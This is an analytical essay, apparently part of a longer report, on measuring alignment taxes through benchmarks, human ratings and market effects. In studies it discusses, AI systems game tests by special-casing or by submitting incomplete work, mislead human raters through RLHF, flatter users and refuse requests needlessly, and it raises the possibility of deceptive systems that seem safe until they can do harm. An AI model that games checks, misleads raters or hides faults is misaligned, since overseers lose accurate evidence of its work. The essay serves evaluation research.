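Tests can also be too strict. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers examined 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details. One set of tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct program that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%,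 the tests checked for features that the description left out.

METR found much less evidence of tests rejecting correct solutions. Maintainers in its study reviewed a small sample of patches that had failed the tests and found acceptable work on only one of 27 problems. The two results may be compatible, because OpenAI counted tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR counted acceptable patches that tests had actually rejected. Most of the failed patches could have been bad even where the tests were faulty.

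OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their published solutions, so the models' training data probably included this material. A rule that stopped a model from relying on memorised solutions could lower its score without making it worse at new problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

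OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a human researcher then judged 200 of these to be broken, while software engineers judged 249 to be broken. The engineers more often found tests that let incomplete work pass, which they named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the other review.

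These faults affect how to interpret the −7.1 tax that Jagadeesh and colleagues found on SWE-Bench Pro. If neither model could pass the broken tasks, a difference of 10 points on the sound 70% would appear as 7 points overall, so the real gain could be larger than it looks. Tests that pass incomplete work could instead create a false gain if the model with trait data submitted more incomplete work. Nothing in their study suggests that it did, but the benchmark score can't rule this out.

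### Ratings that reward persuasion

People can notice faults that tests miss, but they can also approve a wrong answer because it sounds convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this kind of mistaken approval for models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and people had three minutes to judge each answer. Another wrote programs, and people had ten minutes to check each program.

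The team checked these judgments against answers that other people had agreed on without a time limit, and against more thorough tests of the programs. Training raised people's approval by 6 to 9 percentage points on the questions and by 14 points on the programs, but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong answers that people approved also rose, by 24 points on the questions and 18 on the programs. A constraint that undid the effect of training on the programs would have a tax of about +14 points on human approval and almost none on correctness.

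Later work casts doubt on the size of the effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the original code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passages. Training could therefore hardly reward answers for being correct, though it could still reward them for being persuasive.

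When they gave both models the full passages, used a newer language model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of staying flat. They repeated only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human ratings. They also didn't fix and rerun the programming experiment, which had cut off about a third of its problem descriptions. Wen's team told them that limited information was part of a realistic design, since busy people can't check everything either.

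The 24-point figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much ordinary training misleads people. The original experiment still shows that approval can diverge from correctness when judges lack the time or information to check an answer. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive to mislead exists, and say it has already affected products trained on their users' feedback. Preference ratings are least reliable for difficult work, where people can't easily verify the answer and developers most need help.

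### Gold rewards, experts and results in use

A gold reward model like the one Gao and colleagues used avoids these problems only inside the experiment, where its score is the goal by definition. If people would disagree with the gold model, the results could be wrong about what people want, and repeating the experiment wouldn't reveal the error.

Judgments from experts with enough time are closer to the real goal, but they cost too much for large-scale use, as Wen and colleagues note. The cost rises sharply as the tax to be detected gets smaller. Suppose experts judge whether each program works, and the success rates are 55% without a rule and 68% with it. A study that gives each system separate tasks would need about 216 tasks per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 65% and 68%, it would need about 3,900 per system.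 METR's maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches in all, so a study of that size could easily miss a small tax in either direction.

Real work can also require things that benchmarks omit. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of its capabilities index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. He attributes the gap partly to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark.

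Results from actual use are closer still to what a customer pays for. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models at the time could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The trial's result also depended on how well the developers used the tools. A field trial of a safety rule would have the same limitation, and it might end before some benefits or harms appeared.

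### If every measure is a proxy

One could object that these difficulties make the distinction between proxy and goal meaningless. If tests, ratings and expert reviews are all proxies, then a study that claims a positive tax on the proxy reward and a negative tax on the goal has only compared two proxies, and it is unclear why anyone should trust the second more than the first.

A second judge that is no more accurate than the first on a typical answer can still reveal the exaggeration in the first judge's scores, because its own scores weren't used to select the answer. In the earlier best-of-100 example, the selected answer scored 3.55 on average but was worth only 1.77, because of the winner's curse. A second judge with errors of the same size, but independent of the first judge's, would give that answer 1.77 on average.

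This works less well when the judges make similar mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second judge would score the selected answer 2.66 on average and reveal only half the exaggeration. If their errors were identical, it would reveal none. So a second reward model trained on the same ratings is a weaker check than testing whether the program runs.

A withheld measure also becomes less reliable if developers use it to choose between systems. Suppose nine penalty strengths work equally well, but each measured score has random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the nine scores will be about 3 points too high on average. Developers can avoid this error by choosing the penalty strength on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

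Agreement between measures with different faults is stronger evidence than any one of them. Suppose hidden tests, expert reviewers and a field trial all show a negative tax, and each has a 20% chance of getting the sign wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8%. If the same fault affects all three, it could be as high as 20%. METR similarly didn't trust any of its three time horizons for Sol, but it concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not significantly beyond other leading models. This evidence wasn't fully independent, because OpenAI had supplied the other scores.

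The objection is more convincing when people disagree about the goal itself. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that people may not agree on whether a real piece of work was done well. If one editor wants a short report and another wants a thorough one, a rule that shortens reports can have a negative tax for the first and a positive tax for the second. Better measurement won't settle which sign is correct for the tax, so a study has to specify whose goal it measures. Copying a hidden answer is a much clearer case, because neither editor would count it as doing the work.

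### What a study should report

Readers need four pieces of information to interpret an alignment tax:

- The study should give both the proxy reward and a withheld measure of the intended goal, for the systems with and without the constraint. If it reports only a gain on the goal, readers can't tell whether the constraint corrected a flawed proxy or simply helped the system learn. The withheld measure should also play no part in choosing the training settings.
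- The study should describe the baseline, including how much training it received and which prompts it used. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so different prompts could create a tax by themselves. Scores for the base policy would also show whether the constrained system improved on it or only avoided damage.
- The study should explain how it detected and scored cheating, and give the number of cases for each system. It should also report the tax under the other scoring methods. A close inspection of some apparently honest runs would help to estimate how much cheating the researchers missed. But even if 200 randomly chosen runs contain none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%.
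- The study should say how hard each system optimised the proxy, such as the number of answers it searched, the length of training and the KL divergence from the base policy. A series of measurements during training is better than one at the end, because it shows whether stopping the unconstrained system earlier would have achieved the same gain.

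## Does a gain on the intended goal count as a negative tax?

A gain on the intended goal counts as a negative tax if the baseline is a system trained on the same flawed reward without the constraint. It may not count if the baseline is the best system the developer could have built some other way, for example by fixing the reward. People who disagree about negative taxes are often using different baselines.

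### Training on human feedback

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 LessWrong post, uses reinforcement learning from human feedback as its main example. It argues that this training made leading models' answers less toxic and dangerous, and also improved the models' work and conversation so much that every major developer adopted it, probably not out of concern about extinction. It describes GPT-4 as far more useful and far better aligned than GPT-4-base, the version without this training. It also quotes Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), which reported that such training made large models more capable but made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters worse.

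One commenter, apparently the alignment researcher Seth Herd, replied that an alignment tax probably can't go below zero. He pointed out that raters usually reward helpfulness and harmlessness together. He "very much" doubted that telling raters to reward only helpfulness would hurt capabilities, and he expected it to improve them. Users already complain when models refuse requests.

Suppose a base model answers 30 of 100 requests usefully, a model trained for both qualities answers 80, and a model trained only for helpfulness answers 83. The model trained for both has a tax of −50 compared with the base model and +3 compared with the helpfulness-only model. The post refers to the first comparison, and Herd refers to the second.

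Herd made the same point about his own proposal, which he develops in *System 2 Alignment*. An agent would think through the consequences of an action before taking it, which makes it more capable because it can check whether the action will work. Also checking whether the action is ethical takes slightly longer, so that part has a small positive tax even though the technique as a whole helps. He allowed that including safety might reduce development costs, because raters without special instructions will probably judge both effectiveness and ethics, and separating the two takes extra work.

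The authors answered by distinguishing techniques that developers can use for either purpose from techniques that inherently improve both. They put human feedback in the second group, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-4-base in far more than its willingness to say rude things. That is true, but it doesn't answer Herd's objection, because training for helpfulness alone might produce almost all of that difference.

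Herd's prediction is plausible, but it could be wrong because raters who try to reward only helpfulness may also reward flattery or confident fabrications. A second criterion that discouraged these could make the model more helpful in practice. The tax can therefore be negative when measured by the help users get, even though it can't be when measured by the best attainable reward. Jagadeesh and colleagues could have tested this by publishing the capability scores of their control model, which they rewarded for general helpfulness.

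Even the comparison with the base model can mislead, because a base model may be capable of more than it usually produces. In another commenter's example of a positive tax, the base model usually doesn't do the task but occasionally writes professional code, while the trained model reliably writes novice-level code. If each attempt by the base model has a 1 in 20 chance of success, a user who can check its work has a 64% chance of getting at least one professional program from 20 attempts. This user might prefer the base model, although most people would find it nearly useless.

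### Where safety and usefulness part

In 2022, a writer on LessWrong suggested that safety is partly a capability, because a completely unsafe system is also useless. The first cars were so dangerous that engineers had to make them safer before many people could use them. Eventually, further safety features made driving less pleasant or convenient, and manufacturers left some out. On this view, an alignment tax can start negative and become positive as the easy improvements run out.

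The point at which a tax becomes negative depends on what is measured. A reader of the 2022 post proposed judging cars by the time they take per kilometre, with each death counted as a loss of 50 years. By this measure, a speed limiter that adds one minute to each of 30 million journeys adds 500,000 hours. Each life saved offsets about 438,000 hours, so the limiter is a slight net loss if it saves one life and a net gain if it saves two. A buyer who counts only their own journey time sees a loss in both cases.

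The 2022 post also described a more worrying possibility, in which safety and usefulness seem to improve together until a deceptive system gets an opportunity to do harm. Its developers would measure a negative tax until then, even though their safety work hadn't made the system safe. A critic of the 2024 post similarly objected that human feedback trains models to avoid actions that people recognise as bad, which can hide the problems that people don't recognise. The authors replied that it "seems empirically false" that human feedback has made current models less aligned, though they agreed that the method is far from perfect and won't scale.

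Models trained this way may refuse to explain how to make anthrax and still have faults that raters miss. A performance gain is evidence about the tax, but a developer needs separate evidence that the system became safer.

### Three baselines

In the example of the hundred programs, the answer depends on the baseline. Suppose the coding agent wrote 40 working programs before training, 55 after training on the visible tests, and 68 after training on them with a rule against special-casing.

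Now suppose the developer instead repairs the reward by adding hidden tests that catch every broken program, so that the agent is rewarded only for programs that work. Without the rule, the agent writes 74 working programs. The repaired reward does better than the rule because the right solution to six tasks is a table of stored answers, which the rule also forbids.

| Baseline | Working programs in baseline | Working programs with the rule | Tax |
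|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent before training | 40 | 68 | −28 |
| Same reward, no rule | 55 | 68 | −13 |
| Repaired reward, no rule | 74 | 68 | +6 |

Comparing the constrained agent with the untrained one credits the rule with 15 programs that ordinary training added. Comparing it with an agent trained on the same reward without the rule isolates the rule's contribution. Comparing it with an agent trained on the repaired reward shows whether the developer had a better option. By the subset theorem, no constraint can improve on this last baseline if the repair is perfect and the optimiser finds the best policy.

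The policies that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on the true reward are close to this third baseline. In the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks, even the best penalised policies did worse than those policies, although their taxes were large and negative when measured against unpenalised training on the proxy. A penalised policy did clearly better than the one trained on the true reward only on the tomato grid.

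A defender of negative taxes can reply that repairing the reward is itself alignment work. This seems right, since making a system's reward match what its designer wants is a large part of alignment. In the example, the repair has a tax of −19 when measured against the original reward. The rule performs worse than the repaired reward, but this shows only that one alignment method works less well than another, not that alignment reduces performance.

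But this reply doesn't much help a company trying to sell an agent trained with the rule. A competitor with no interest in safety would also want to repair the reward, because its customers want programs that work. Its agent would then write 74 working programs instead of 55, and the rule would no longer give the first company an advantage.

The advantage lasts longer if the reward is harder to repair. Hidden tests take time to write, and a competitor's tests might catch only some of the broken programs. If the competitor's agent wrote 62 working programs, the rule's tax would be −6 when measured against the partly repaired reward. The competitor could also add the rule to its own training, since an imperfect reward still leaves errors for the rule to correct. A fair comparison would give both developers the same budget.

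One commenter on the 2024 post went further, arguing that the baseline should be the best other use of the money. Suppose a safety method raises a model's score by 3 points, and spending the same amount on more training data would raise it by 5. The method's tax is −3 points compared with spending nothing and +2 compared with buying the data. The authors replied that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities. That could be true, but it is a much stronger claim than that a technique improves on doing nothing, and their GPT-4 example doesn't establish it.

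### Faster progress towards both kinds of AI

A negative tax on today's systems also doesn't mean that safe AI is easier to build than dangerous AI. Another commenter pointed out that alignment work can make AI more useful on average even if a friendly transformative AI is harder to build than a dangerous one. The commenter therefore thought it "way too hasty" to treat a negative average tax as a reason for optimism.

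Suppose researchers are 10 years away from a dangerous system and 14 years away from a safe one. A new alignment technique makes today's models more useful, which speeds up research. If it brings both systems two years closer, the gap is still four years. If it brings the dangerous system three years closer and the safe one only one year closer, the gap grows to six years. The technique has a negative tax in both cases, but in the second it makes the situation worse.

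The post accepts the distinction. It calls for techniques that would change which approach the most ambitious developers choose, and doesn't celebrate every capability gain that comes out of alignment research. Such a technique would have to beat every alternative those developers know about, including a repaired reward and more training data. It would also have to stay safe as systems become more capable.

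They also surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, and about 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. This suggests that many researchers would consider such a technique plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone has found one.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A technique can also appear to have a negative tax because its "safety" gain is really a capability gain. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how often safety benchmarks allow this mistake. They combined each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks into one score, giving more weight to the benchmarks that best separated the models. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and results on various safety benchmarks, with every safety score oriented so that higher meant safer.

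| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Causes less harm in text adventure games | −50% |
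| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A developer could therefore train a larger model, report higher scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA, and present a gain in general capability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*.

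Suppose that among ordinary models, every 10 additional points of capability come with 8 more points on a truthfulness test. A new method raises capability by 5 points and truthfulness by 4. Its alignment tax is −5, but any other way of gaining those 5 points of capability would probably have raised truthfulness just as much. If the method raised truthfulness by 9 points instead, the extra 5 would be better evidence of a safety improvement.

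The choice of formula can create the same confusion. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The Brier score averages the squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, so it also rewards accuracy. Lower scores are better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24, which is worse than the score of about 0.10 for an overconfident model that is right 90% of the time and always 99% confident. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

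These correlations compare different models, not the same model with and without a safety measure, so they don't measure an alignment tax. The correlation for biosecurity is −88% because stronger models know more about dangerous biology. That figure doesn't measure how much useful work a model would lose if its developer removed that knowledge.

A commenter on the companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, argued that newer models are more capable but have probably also had more safety work done on them, which could explain some of the positive correlations. The negative correlation could also reverse if developers started removing knowledge about weapons from their best models. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations aren't evidence of an intrinsic or causal connection, but still considered them a practical starting point for working out which safety problems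 will persist as models grow.

Later work supports treating safety and capability as partly separate. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that safety fine-tuning reduced agents' vulnerabilities substantially more than general capability gains alone would predict. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people may reasonably judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't. In that case, a safety measure may have to remove a capability, so some loss of performance is intended.

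*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, AgentHarm, gives agents harmful tasks and scores them by how little they complete. The score ignores whether the agent refused, so an agent that tries and fails also counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models on a science test, was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, but we can't tell from the score alone whether it refused or failed. A change that made an agent incompetent would improve its AgentHarm score while making it much worse at useful work.

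Wang and colleagues also checked whether models with higher safety scores did more or less useful work. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, they found no significant relationship between any of three safety scores and success on customer-service tasks. But with about 20 models, they could reliably detect only correlations of roughly 0.62 or stronger, so fairly strong relationships in either direction remain possible.

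Small samples had already misled the researchers once. Across 18 models, the correlation between the AgentHarm score and the score on recognising harmless behaviour was +0.02, but among the first seven it had been −0.64. Anyone looking for an alignment tax might have taken the earlier figure as evidence that safer models are overcautious.

### What buyers respond to

Developers respond to the performance that affects their sales, which may not match any of these measures. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argues that customers who care about a particular capability will leave an aligned model if a similar but less aligned model performs better on that capability. He thinks even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive, because customers who use models through an API (a connection to their own software) can easily switch suppliers.

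Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with safety restrictions that made some legitimate uses harder. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. He cautions that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways.

He also gives an example in which alignment made a product more attractive. On prompts from OpenAI's users, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples. People could see the difference, so the developer didn't need a benchmark to prove it. But the comparison didn't count the effect of content restrictions, which Leike thinks may add a tax of their own.

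A safety measure that improves real work can still reduce sales if buyers rely on test scores. In the example of the hundred programs, the rule lowers the number of visible tests passed by 25 and raises the number of working programs by 13. If a buyer gives a weight of w to the test score and 1 − w to working programs, the change in the agent's appeal is

$$13(1 - w) - 25w = 13 - 38w$$

The rule makes the agent more attractive only if w is below about 0.34. A buyer who checks the programs would pay more for the agent with the rule, but one who weights both equally would choose the agent without it.

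A company with experienced programmers could discover in a trial that many programs pass their tests but aren't usable, as METR's maintainers did. But a buyer who can't judge code might notice only when the software fails.

That delay also affects the developer's incentives. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* defines an alignment tax as an investment in alignment that a company expects to reduce its profits over the next 3 to 12 months, and an alignment windfall as one it expects to increase them. If the rule loses sales at launch and wins back customers two years later, it is a tax by this definition even though it eventually pays for itself. The post also argues that companies choose only among the taxes and windfalls they know about, so researchers could change what companies do by discovering and publicising windfalls.

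Competitive pressure against alignment taxes may be weaker than Leike suggests. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) points out that small taxes are intolerable only in an efficient market, and expects the market for advanced AI to be very inefficient. If buyers can't easily compare products or have few suppliers to choose from, a developer can lose some performance and still compete. But the same inefficiency reduces the commercial advantage of a negative tax, because buyers who overlook a small loss may also overlook a small gain.

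The same post argues that some capabilities have no buyers. An AI that could plan billions of years ahead would be worth no more to today's customers than one that plans much less far ahead, so preventing such plans would impose a negligible tax. The restricted AI might still score lower on a benchmark of long-range planning. This supports measuring the tax on work that customers want rather than on everything a system could do.

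Leike thinks performance taxes matter less when a developer uses AI for its own alignment research, because the developer can judge the work directly and doesn't need to win customers with it. If the computing power for this research would normally cost 1% as much as developing a new AI system, a tax of 1,000% would raise the cost to 11%. A developer might accept that for research, but a product with the same tax would probably find no buyers.
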